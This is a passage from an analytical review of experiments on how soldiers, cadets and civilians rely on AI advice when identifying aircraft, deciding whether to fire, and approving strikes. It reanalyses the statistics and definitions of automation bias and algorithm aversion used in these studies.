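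The evidence for the right-hand end of the curve is also weaker than it looks. A quarter of respondents scored above about 0.31 on the combined index, which runs from 0 to 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. The regression coefficients put the peak at about 0.42, so more than three-quarters of respondents were on the rising part of the curve. The same coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1.0, which no one reached, and about 19% at the highest scores in the sample, almost the same as at the lowest. The raw averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22, so the decline probably isn't an artefact of the model, but the evidence for it comes from a minority of the sample.

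An analysis of accuracy gives better evidence for the last part of the theory. Horowitz and Kahn calculated how often a switch to the adviser's answer replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share rose from around 50% for those with little background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most. Someone whose first answers are right half the time, and who switches regardless of the quality of the advice, would average 50%. The figure of nearly 70% therefore suggests that some people could tell which advice to take.

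A participant who confused the two types of aircraft, and whose first answers were right only 30% of the time, would also score 70% by switching blindly. The analysis selects people with low practice scores, so it may include some who made this mistake. Separating the two explanations would require each group's first-answer accuracy. The experiment also did not directly measure overconfidence by comparing how well people thought they understood AI with how well they actually did. The Dunning-Kruger effect remains a plausible explanation of the curve, but a simpler one, that moderate exposure to AI makes people more willing to try it, would fit the switching rates equally well.

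### The same task at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect people who identify aircraft for a living to perform this task differently. In 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age was about 22 in both groups.

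Before any adviser appeared, the cadets identified 77% of the practice images correctly, while the public identified 52%. The cadets also scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, and 59% of them were studying science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public.

The cadets then changed their answers less often than the public did. The study's summary statistics list switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but its discussion of the results gives 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference. The lower figures may count only changes towards the advice. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

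The cadets also paid more attention to how the survey described the adviser. In the lower set of figures, they switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The young members of the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The West Point researchers see this as a sign of justified confidence, meaning that the cadets' expectations of a system match its real accuracy.

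That description doesn't quite fit, because the real accuracy was the same in both cases. The cadets believed a claim about testing and acted on it. This is sensible when the claim is true, and a soldier who ignores test results will misjudge both good and bad systems. But the experiment cannot show that cadets would notice when a system performs worse than its description. In an air-defence battery, an operator with the same habit would depend heavily on whoever wrote the description.

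Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. The public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment provides no good evidence of automation bias in either group under the comparative definition.

### Counting the cadets' errors

The West Point researchers' main comparison used only AI advice on the five easier images, where participants could have checked the answer themselves. They counted a switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias. Cadets made such a switch in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). This is the outcome definition, applied only to commission errors. The design could not produce omission errors because participants who received no advice had no second decision to make.

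A regression on only the trials with wrong advice gives higher rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The rates roughly double because the regression leaves out the trials with right advice, in which nobody could have followed wrong advice. Those made up about half of the 516 and 1,592 trials.

A stricter measure would also leave out trials in which the participant's first answer was already wrong, since wrong advice then changed nothing. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach and others) uses this measure, counting only right first answers that became wrong after wrong advice, which it calls negative consultations. The West Point study does not report how often first answers were right in the timed rounds. If participants were as accurate in those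 rounds as during practice, dividing 8.3% by 0.77 and 18.2% by 0.52 gives estimates of about 10.8% and 35% for the stricter rates.

| Trials in the denominator | Cadets who switched to a wrong answer | Public who switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Those with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Those with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimated) | about 11% | about 35% |

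Time pressure probably made first answers less accurate than in practice, which would raise both estimates. If cadets' first answers were right 65% of the time and the public's 50%, the estimates would be about 13% for cadets and 36% for the public. With any of these denominators, cadets were less likely than the public to abandon a right answer because of the AI's advice, and the gap is widest with the strictest denominator.

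The figures for algorithm aversion, which the researchers define as rejecting correct advice, are harder to accept. They report it in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to take correct advice.

The analysis seems to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, although according to the description of the method it selected only cases in which the AI contradicted that answer. Each participant saw five easier images, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice. The 702 members of the public should therefore have had about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easy trials with AI advice, and the 236 cadets about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524. Disagreements should make up half of these, or 780 and 262. The reported totals are 1,592 and 516, which are close to the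 numbers for all easy trials with AI advice.

The cadets' own results also suggest this. When advice that disagrees with a first answer is correct, the first answer must be wrong. If all 516 trials were disagreements, the 229 in which cadets rejected correct advice would mean that their first answers were wrong at least 44% of the time. Because the advice was random, their accuracy on the easier images would then be 56% or less, down from 77% during practice. Time pressure could have caused a fall that large, but it would be surprising on images that participants could still check.

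Disagreements with AI and human advisers together would also number about 1,560 and 524, which could explain the reported totals. But this explanation contradicts the statement that the analysis covered only AI advice, and it still requires the same steep fall in the cadets' accuracy. The totals therefore more likely include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, though this is an inference. Counts of each outcome, split by whether the first answer was right, would show which explanation is correct.

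If the scoring includes trials in which the AI agrees with the person, "aversion" covers people who made no mistake. When a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly, the AI agrees, and the cadet keeps the answer, the scoring appears to record a rejection of correct advice because the cadet did not switch. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would count as averse in half of all trials.

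Half is also about the highest possible score, because only half the advice was right. People who seldom switch will score a little below half whatever they think of algorithms, and neither group switched often. That alone could explain why the two figures are so close. It would also explain why aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, a difference the researchers treat as a finding about how people discount advice.

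By a rough estimate, about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have had correct advice, and at their practice accuracy the cadets would already have been right in about 199 of those. Most of their 229 cases of "aversion" could therefore be cadets keeping a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. That would leave around 30 true rejections, a number too sensitive to small changes in these assumptions to yield a useful rate. For the public, the same calculation gives about 414 confirmed correct answers among 718 cases of "aversion". The published percentages don't show whether cadets accepted correct advice more readily than the public did.

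### Why the cadets made fewer errors

The West Point researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI caused the difference, although they say that determining the cause is beyond the scope of their study. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline. The experiment included no training, and no one tested the cadets before they entered the academy. The study compared two groups that already differed in many ways, several of which could have produced the result.

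The most obvious difference between the groups is skill at the task. The cadets scored 77% in practice and the public 52%. If both groups assumed that the AI was right 70% of the time, the cadets would have been correct to keep their own answers and the public correct to switch. The public would then have followed more wrong advice without being any more biased.

The researchers tried to deal with this by including practice accuracy in the regression, along with age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. With these held equal, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 0.4 times the public's. But five images with two possible answers each are a poor test of skill, because someone who is only guessing can easily score one or four out of five. If luck on each image is independent, chance accounts for roughly three-quarters of the variation in the public's practice scores.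 Controlling for such a noisy score removes only part of the difference in skill, and the rest may show up as an effect of being at West Point.

Effort may also matter. The practice images were unobscured and had no time limit, yet the public did barely better than chance. Many respondents may not have understood the task or tried hard, which is a common problem in online surveys. People who guessed the first time have no reason to defend their guess. Cadets answering questions about a military task at a military academy probably took it more seriously.

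In the researchers' own regression, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the other factors were included, which gives little support to their emphasis on knowledge of AI. The regression tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country data. Still, if better knowledge of AI is what protected the cadets, one would expect some sign of it among individuals as well as between the groups.

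Attitudes to AI are another possible explanation. *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on how people review AI suggestions, found that these attitudes predicted performance better than anything else it measured, and that sceptics caught more of the AI's errors. The cadets were more sceptical than the public that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. More cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 percentage points, while the public leaned towards agreement by 26.6 points. But the cadets were also more excited about AI, and their overall trust score was slightly higher than the public's (0.61 compared with 0.59). The overall measure of attitudes also did not predict errors in the West Point regression. A general trust score may be too broad to capture the particular doubt that makes someone check an answer.

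The public was also surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to many more people. The researchers argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point explains why the images are comparable, but people's willingness to follow an algorithm may still have changed. The researchers accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect greater exposure to AI tools since 2022.

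All the cadets came from an American academy, while the 702 civilians came from nine countries, and the regression did not control for country. Comparing the cadets with young American civilians alone would be a simple but rough check. If the 702 were spread evenly across the countries, only about 78 would be American, and together they would have completed fewer than 90 easy trials in which the AI's advice was wrong.

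The experiment is fairly good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less often than these civilians, but weak evidence that their training was the reason. A stronger test of the training would give the same task, in the same year, to new cadets and to those about to graduate, or assign some cadets at random to a course on AI.

### Earlier evidence from soldiers and aviators

The West Point researchers present their results as the first experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population, but that claim is hard to accept without qualification given earlier experiments. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* found that the reliability of the identification system affected how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged. This is direct evidence of how soldiers act on a faulty aid, whether or not it was called automation bias.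 A 2024 Australian experiment, grouped with the shoot-or-hold simulations in the next section, is another possible precedent.

In a more recent US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty military aviators on simulated cockpit tasks. The aviators could hand four of the tasks to automation, either on their own initiative or when the system prompted them. The automation was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. Ranes and colleagues recorded how long each aviator left the automation on and how often they followed its prompts.

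Each additional 10% of automation use by the aviators was associated with a 1.06-point increase in task score. They were more likely to follow the automation's prompts when their workload was high. These results don't measure how often the aviators accepted wrong recommendations, so they can't be used to assess automation bias under the outcome definition. The results are relevant to the calibration definition, because if performance kept improving as use increased, at least some of these aviators were probably using the automation too little.

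Ranes and colleagues also asked the aviators how much they trusted automation, both in general and after each trial, but neither answer predicted how much they used it. With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the West Point survey questions, which the researchers cite as further evidence that cadets are better calibrated. The same caution applies to earlier work on what American service members say about AI. Brookings' *Trust but verify* (2024), for instance, reports that their trust depends on a system's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight, but they may act differently when an algorithm contradicts them.

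The West Point claim is easier to defend in a narrower form. The experiment may well be the first to record how often members of a military institution abandon a correct answer when something labelled AI gives them wrong advice, and to compare them with civilians on the same task. If it was ever the largest study of its kind, it will not be for long, since Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints the abstract of a study with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

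The "military population" was also narrow, consisting of 236 students between 21 and 26 years old. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He and his co-researchers suggest repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces and officers later in their careers, any of whom might be more prone to follow wrong advice than the cadets were.

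## Two shoot-or-hold simulations with opposite results

Participants in the aircraft task only had to identify planes, but two other experiments also had people decide whether to fire a weapon. In a drone simulation at the University of California, Merced, people changed their minds in most cases when a robot disagreed with them, even though the robot's opinions were random. At the Australian Defence Force Academy, trainee officers with a simulated gun made about equally good decisions whether the labels on their screen were right, wrong or absent.

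### A robot with random opinions

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) describe the drone simulation in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a check mark for enemies, and four carried a tilde for civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had unlimited time to recall which symbol it had carried, and they rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

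The robot then agreed with the participant in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants identified the target a second time, heard the robot's reaction, and chose whether to launch a missile. They never found out whether they had been right. To encourage them to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and explained that sparing an enemy would also cost civilian lives. The robot told participants that it could process the target images but could make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs.

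In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates took part for course credit. About half sat opposite a life-size humanoid robot and the rest saw it projected on a screen, but the robot's physical presence made no measurable difference. The students changed their answers in 58.3% of the trials in which the robot disagreed with them and in 1.2% of those in which it agreed. When it disagreed, their decisions about the missile went against their own first identification in 61.9% of cases. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8% of the time.

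A random adviser that disagrees with someone who is right 72.1% of the time is right in only 27.9% of those cases. If the students had switched in 58.3% of disagreements with no sense of which ones, their accuracy would have been

0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 0.463,

or about 46%. They did better than that, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. If their first answers were as accurate in disagreements as overall, every 1,000 disagreements began with 721 right answers and 279 wrong ones. To make 583 switches and finish with 538 right answers, the students must have abandoned 383 of the right answers and 200 of the wrong ones. They therefore gave up 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. In the terms that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, relative AI reliance was 72% and relative self-reliance was 47%. The total of 119% compares with 100% for switching at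 random.

For the second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues recruited 423 American adults online, with an average age of 42, and paid them $4.50 each. The task was the same, but the researchers varied how human the robot seemed. One group saw the humanoid on their screen, another saw a camera-equipped box that talked in the same way, and a third saw the same box, which explained the task aloud but gave its verdicts only as text.

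| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Right if they had switched blindly at that rate | 46.3% | 44.8% |

The online adults did slightly worse than if they had switched blindly. By the same calculation, they gave up 70% of their right answers and only 62% of their wrong ones. This is hard to reconcile with the study's own regression, which found that participants were significantly more likely to switch when their first answer was wrong. The percentages would show skill at choosing when to switch only if first answers were right more than 75% of the time in the trials with disagreement, compared with 65% overall. That would be a strange coincidence, since the robot's disagreement did not depend on whether the first answer was right.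 The regression compares answers within each person, so both results could also hold if the more accurate participants switched more, but that would be surprising too. Someone could settle the matter using the study's public data. For now, the second experiment is good evidence that people relied heavily on the robot, but it does little to show that they could tell when it was right.

### Did participants rely on the robot too much?

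The robot was right only half the time, and participants were more accurate than that without it, so they relied on it far too much. But their accuracy fell less than some accounts suggest. UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), reports that about 50% of final choices were accurate, but that figure covers only the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, participants kept nearly all their answers. Over all 12 trials, accuracy would have fallen from about 72% to 63% among the students and from 65% to 53% among the online adults.

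Participants did not know the robot's true reliability and had reason to expect it to be higher. Remembering which of eight pictures had a check mark is hard for a person who saw each for less than a second, but easy for a computer with a camera. The online adults rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. If they believed the robot was more accurate than they were, and both kinds of mistake were about equally bad, they followed it too rarely. By the same standard, so did the public in the nine-country aircraft survey.

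Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often. In principle they could, since a person who is right 72% of the time should disagree with an independent aid that is right 90% of the time in about 32% of cases, and this robot disagreed in 50%. But over 12 trials that is the difference between about four disagreements and six, which few people would notice. Someone who is only guessing should also expect to disagree with any aid, good or bad, half the time. Participants' average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, so many may have taken the disagreements as a sign of their own poor memory.

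The researchers think people switched because they felt unsure and trusted the robot's competence. Participants who switched had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49, while those who kept their answer against the robot's advice had rated it at about 66. People who thought the robot more intelligent also switched more often. The researchers take this as evidence that trust in its competence, and not just a wish to conform, led people to switch. However, participants rated the robot's intelligence after the task, and someone who has just deferred to a robot six times may rate it highly to make sense of having done so.

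When the robot disagreed with them, participants were less willing to switch from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to hold back. The experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have deferred less to a person who gave the same random opinions.

The researchers acknowledge that the task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures" and was not especially stressful. They recommend testing soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff.

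### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian team tested people closer to that description, 81 trainee officers from the army, navy and air force. Most were in their third year at the academy, and only four said they had combat experience. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report the experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, and Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*.

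Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission 500 metres away. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared near the colleagues. In six clips the stranger held a rifle or a camera, and in the other six a handgun or a phone. Trainees could fire by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. Their orders required "positive identification of hostile intent", so the researchers counted it as correct to shoot a stranger with a weapon and to hold fire on one with a camera or phone.

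A third of the clips had correct text labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third had none. The labels were like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that detects and names objects in video. In August 2024, 54 trainees watched clear footage, and the labels had no effect. The researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the same clips and showed them to another 27 trainees in September.

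Labels made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in either round. With clear footage, trainees made the correct decision in 78.6% of clips with correct labels, 78.2% of those with no label and 75.9% of those with wrong labels. With blurred footage, the figures were 69.4%, 66.7% and 72.2%, so trainees did best when the labels were wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say these percentages cover only the rifle-and-camera clips, but they average to the overall accuracy in each round, so they probably cover all the clips.

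The object in the stranger's hands made a much larger difference. In the statistical model, when the label was wrong and clear footage showed a person in military clothing, trainees decided correctly 94% of the time if the person held a rifle but only 32% of the time if the person held a camera. With blurred footage, these figures fell to 87% and 20%. In both cases, most trainees shot the person holding a camera. The researchers attributed this to the camera's unusual shape.

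This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that trainees hesitated to fire. They report that in clear footage trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. If half of the clips showed an armed person, those figures would give an overall accuracy of 82.5%, but the actual figure was 77.6%. The numbers fit if 96.1% is instead the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 68.9% is the share of shots that were right. On that reading, trainees fired in about 68% of the clear clips and shot about 42% of the unarmed people in them, rising to 53% in the blurred round. That would make them too ready to shoot, which agrees with the results for the camera.

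### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

A result may fail to reach statistical significance only because the experiment was too small. Readers can use the published coefficients and standard errors to estimate how large an undetected effect the labels could have had.

The coefficients are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of right decisions divided by the number of wrong ones. Each compares one kind of label with the average of all three conditions, so no single coefficient measures the gap between correct and wrong labels. If b₁ is the coefficient for correct labels and b₂ is the one for no label, the value for wrong labels is −b₁ − b₂. The gap between correct and wrong labels is therefore

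b₁ − (−b₁ − b₂) = 2b₁ + b₂.

In the clear rifle-and-camera clips, b₁ is 0.00 and b₂ is 0.14, so the gap is 0.14. When the three conditions are equally common, the standard error of this gap is about √3 times that of a single coefficient, here 1.73 × 0.21 = 0.36. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.57 to 0.85.

The table below converts the log-odds into trainees' estimated accuracy with correct labels, assuming they are right half the time with wrong labels.

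| Clips | Gap in log-odds | Accuracy with correct labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle or camera, clear | 0.14 | 53% | 36% to 70% |
| Rifle or camera, blurred | −0.27 | 43% | 21% to 68% |
| Handgun or phone, clear | 0.73 | 67% | 38% to 88% |
| Handgun or phone, blurred | −0.25 | 44% | 16% to 76% |

Roughly combining the four rows gives 52%, with an interval from 40% to 64%. The best estimate is close to no effect, but a practically important effect is still possible. For example, at the upper end of the first row's interval, correct labels would raise the share of trainees who held fire on the person with the camera from 32% to about 53%. This experiment could easily have missed an improvement of that size.

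The table of predicted probabilities in Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' paper shows correct labels raising accuracy on the blurred rifle clips from 87% to 90%, but their coefficients imply a fall to 84%. They seem to have changed only one of the two codes that represent the label when calculating the table. The discrepancy does not affect their finding that the labels had no significant effect.

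The model also assumes that labels have the same effect, in log-odds, whatever the person is holding. A label might have little effect when the object is a rifle that everyone recognises and a much larger one when it is a strange-looking camera, so a separate estimate for each object would have been more informative.

However, the Australian experiment was large enough to detect an effect like the one in the drone simulation. The two can be compared by the difference in final accuracy between trials with right advice and trials with wrong advice. For the students in the drone simulation, this difference equals the switching rate when the robot disagreed minus the rate when it agreed, which is 58.3 − 1.2 = 57 percentage points. About 91% of their answers were right after right advice and 34% after wrong advice. In the Australian experiment, accuracy was about three points higher with correct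 labels than with incorrect ones when the footage was clear, and about three points lower when it was blurred. On the scale in the table, the students' result would be about 95%, above the upper limit in every row, so chance is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two experiments.

### Why the results differed

Dobos and colleagues first suggest that trainees discounted the labels because the briefing had warned that the labels could be wrong. But the robot in the drone simulation also said that it could make mistakes, and people followed it anyway, so a warning alone cannot explain the difference. The trainees' warning was stronger. It was part of a ten-minute briefing that covered the limits of automatic target recognition, whereas the robot gave its own warning and then agreed with each participant's answer in a practice trial.

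They also suggest that people trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar technology, especially when the stakes are high. This fits a difference between the designs. The trainees could keep looking at the stranger until the clip ended. In the drone simulation, the symbol was gone and nothing in the photograph that reappeared could reveal which one it had carried, so participants had only a faint memory to weigh against the robot's assessment.

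The trainees were often wrong, so their ability to see the right answer cannot fully explain the result. Their confidence may matter more than their accuracy. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked after each clip whether trainees felt they had decided correctly, and most said yes even when they had not. Blurring the clips made trainees less accurate, but they were more confident in the blurred round than in the clear one. The second round therefore lacked the doubt it needed to test whether uncertain people rely on labels. In the drone simulation, participants were unsure from the start, and those who felt more confident were more likely to resist the robot.

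The trainees' reports partly contradict this explanation. With clear footage and correct labels, they said in 51.8% of responses that the labels had not affected them. With blurred footage, that answer was less common, and they called the effect of wrong labels negative in 45.2% of responses. If labels had influenced so many decisions, wrong labels should have lowered accuracy in the blurred round, but they did not. The trainees may have meant that a wrong label distracted or annoyed them, not that it changed their decision.

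Because trainees could see the scene, they could also notice the software's mistakes. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first wrong one, and since half the labels were wrong, most had a chance to notice one early. The drone participants received equally unreliable advice but couldn't check it during a trial or afterwards. Being able to check the advice may explain as much of the difference in results as the trainees' trust in what they saw, but the two are hard to separate because both depend on the evidence staying in view.

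Dobos and colleagues suggest that the Australian result may show under-reliance on AI, but participants were right about three-quarters of the time and the labels only half the time, so ignoring the labels was good calibration, at least on average. The result also gives little support to the claim by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues that some of the ethical concern about such systems "is not warranted, or is at least premature", because that concern is mainly about software that is right often enough for soldiers to stop checking it. The researchers recommend that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time.

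The second drone experiment largely rules out the talking robot as the explanation for the difference. Participants switched in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking box and 65.1% with the box that gave its verdicts as text. Speech and gestures added only three or four percentage points. A robot's appearance may matter more in other settings. UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of Holbrook's laboratory, describes later virtual-reality simulations of fires and shootings in which people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones.

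The content of the text may matter more than whether a robot spoke it. The box showed an answer to the question participants had just answered, and they then had to answer it again. The Australian labels only named objects in the picture, and trainees still had to judge whether the person was hostile. A label is easier to overlook, or to treat as one detail among many, than a direct contradiction. Participants almost never switched when the robot agreed with them, so being asked the same question twice does not by itself make people switch.

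Military training is another possible explanation. West Point cadets also followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but the drone simulation had no soldiers and the Australian experiment had no civilians, so the effect of training can't be separated from the other differences between them. Another study of cadets gives some reason to doubt that training is enough. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with an adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a dilemma and chose, on a five-point scale, how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice.

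After written advice to minimise total deaths by sacrificing civilians, 49% of cadets with the robot adviser and 48% of those with the human adviser changed their choice. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed did so again. These changes are not errors, because the dilemma has no correct answer. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds just because they were asked again. Still, military cadets can evidently be about as open to written advice from a machine as from a person when they have no visible evidence to check it against.

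The Australian team's earlier pilot study is a further reason for caution. *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023) describes how role players acted out scenes live in front of a camera on a disabled remote weapon while an operator elsewhere watched them on a screen with AI labels. According to Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, the pilot suggested that labels had some influence on moral decisions, but the larger and more controlled experiment did not confirm this. They acknowledge that the newer clips were repetitive, that the enemy behaved in an obviously hostile way, and that some trainees felt no urgency, all of which could have made the labels seem unnecessary.

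A fairly simple experiment could test the main explanations. Researchers could show trainees and civilians the same clips, with labels that are right 80% of the time, and cut the video for half of each group before they decide. If people defer because they lose visible evidence, both groups should follow the labels more often when the video is cut. If training protects people, trainees should still follow fewer wrong labels than civilians who are equally accurate without labels.

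## Israeli personnel approving strikes proposed by AI or by human analysts

Unlike participants in the drone and gunner simulations, an officer who approves air strikes may never see the target. The officer receives a proposal from intelligence analysts or software, with some supporting information, and decides whether to approve the strike. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied this kind of decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close replica of an AI decision aid that a military uses for targeting, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

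Participants decided whether to approve simulated strikes based on intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts. Some strikes were expected to harm civilians much more than others. In a description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the three researchers wrote that participants might defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might rely more on people because AI has limitations and it is unclear who answers for its errors.

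*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that Israeli personnel approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when collateral damage was high. More detailed information eliminated this gap, and the study found no evidence of automation bias in this context.

The second experiment added the extra detail, which was three points of source data for the strike scenarios, according to a reader's summary of the paper in a comment on Schneier on Security. In the abstract, the researchers claim only that such "explainable AI" features reduce the aversion, not that they eliminate it. A gap can stop being statistically significant without disappearing. Suppose the 2,015 participants were split evenly between the two experiments and the two sources, with about 500 people in each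 group, and each made one decision. If about half approved, the margin of error on the gap in either experiment would be about six percentage points, and the margin on the change in the gap between experiments would be about nine. Several decisions per person would narrow these margins, while looking only at strikes with high collateral damage would widen them.

If everyone in the second experiment saw the source data, it is unclear whether the data caused the smaller gap. Participants were randomly assigned to see AI or human intelligence, but not necessarily to one experiment or the other. If they were not, any other difference between the participants in the two experiments could have contributed.

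### The same gap with different reliability

Under the comparative definition, automation bias means accepting from a machine what one would question from a person. The result is good evidence against this, because the participants were more willing to approve strikes proposed by human analysts than strikes proposed by AI. Under the calibration definition, whether they showed automation bias depends on how often each source is right, which cannot be inferred from the difference in approval.

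Suppose, for illustration, that officers approve 80% of the AI's proposals and 90% of the analysts', and that a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed enemy. Officers should then approve a strike only if the target is more than 90% likely to be genuine. If they know only a proposal's source, these approval rates can mean four different things.

| AI's targets that are genuine | Analysts' targets that are genuine | Best policy | What the officers' approvals amount to |
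|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Approve everything | Too little reliance on both |
| 70% | 70% | Approve nothing | Too much reliance on both |
| 95% | 70% | Approve only the AI's proposals | Too little reliance on the AI, too much on analysts |
| 70% | 95% | Approve only the analysts' proposals | Too much reliance on the AI, too little on analysts |

The gap is ten points in every row, so a researcher comparing the two sources would report algorithm aversion each time. But in the second and fourth rows, the officers also rely on the AI far too much. They approve 80 of every 100 strikes it proposes, and about 24 of those 80 hit the wrong target. The "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in the Israeli team's abstract is therefore compatible with the outcome that critics of these systems fear.

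Researchers need scenarios with a correct answer, like the Australian team's clips, to find out which row applies. The Israeli team reports differences in approval, not accuracy. Varying the collateral damage does not by itself create a correct answer, since officers can reasonably disagree about how much civilian harm a target justifies. A few extreme cases might be clear enough to score, such as a strike expected to kill many civilians for almost no military gain. Participants also assessed a proposal they were given, so they had no first answer to switch from.

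The gap labeled "algorithm aversion" may instead come from deference to human analysts. An officer may find it awkward to reject a colleague's work, or may feel that a named colleague would share the blame if the strike went wrong. Such deference would produce the same gap even if officers judged the AI's proposals entirely on their merits. A third group, given the same intelligence with no source attached, would help to separate deference to colleagues from distrust of software.

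### Civilian harm and modest doubt

Shereshevsky connects the result to earlier research in which people were reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes were high. Such reluctance could explain why the gap was largest for strikes with high collateral damage, but a modest doubt about the AI that does not vary with the stakes could also explain it.

Let V be the value of hitting a genuine target, C the harm to civilians nearby, and p the probability that the target is genuine. The civilians suffer whether or not the target is genuine, so the strike has an expected benefit of pV − C. The officer should approve it only if

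p > C / V.

If V is 10, the strike needs a probability above 0.4 when C is 4 and above 0.8 when C is 8. An officer who thinks the analysts are right 85% of the time and the AI 70% of the time will approve both proposals when C is 4 but only the analysts' proposal when C is 8, even though the officer's opinion of the AI hasn't changed.

The law of armed conflict does not set a numerical ratio, but its rule of proportionality requires commanders to weigh civilian harm against the military advantage they expect. An officer who follows that rule and has slightly less confidence in the software than in human analysts would show a larger gap between approvals of human and AI proposals when more civilians are at risk. Whether this is a bias depends on whether the lower confidence is justified. Asking participants how likely they thought each target was to be genuine would help distinguish lower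 confidence in the software from reluctance to let a machine influence a dangerous decision.

### Closing the gap

The measured aversion in the second experiment could have fallen because officers approved more of the AI's proposals or because they approved fewer of the analysts' proposals. In the first case, the explanations led to more strikes, and in the second, the source data led to fewer. An army would need to know which happened before treating the experiment as a reason to add explanations to its software.

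The researchers also conclude that explanations promote "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. The best evidence would be participants approving well-supported strikes more often and badly supported ones less often. Researchers could test this directly by making the source data contradict the recommendation in half of the scenarios. Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt the conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance but did not help people catch the AI's mistakes.

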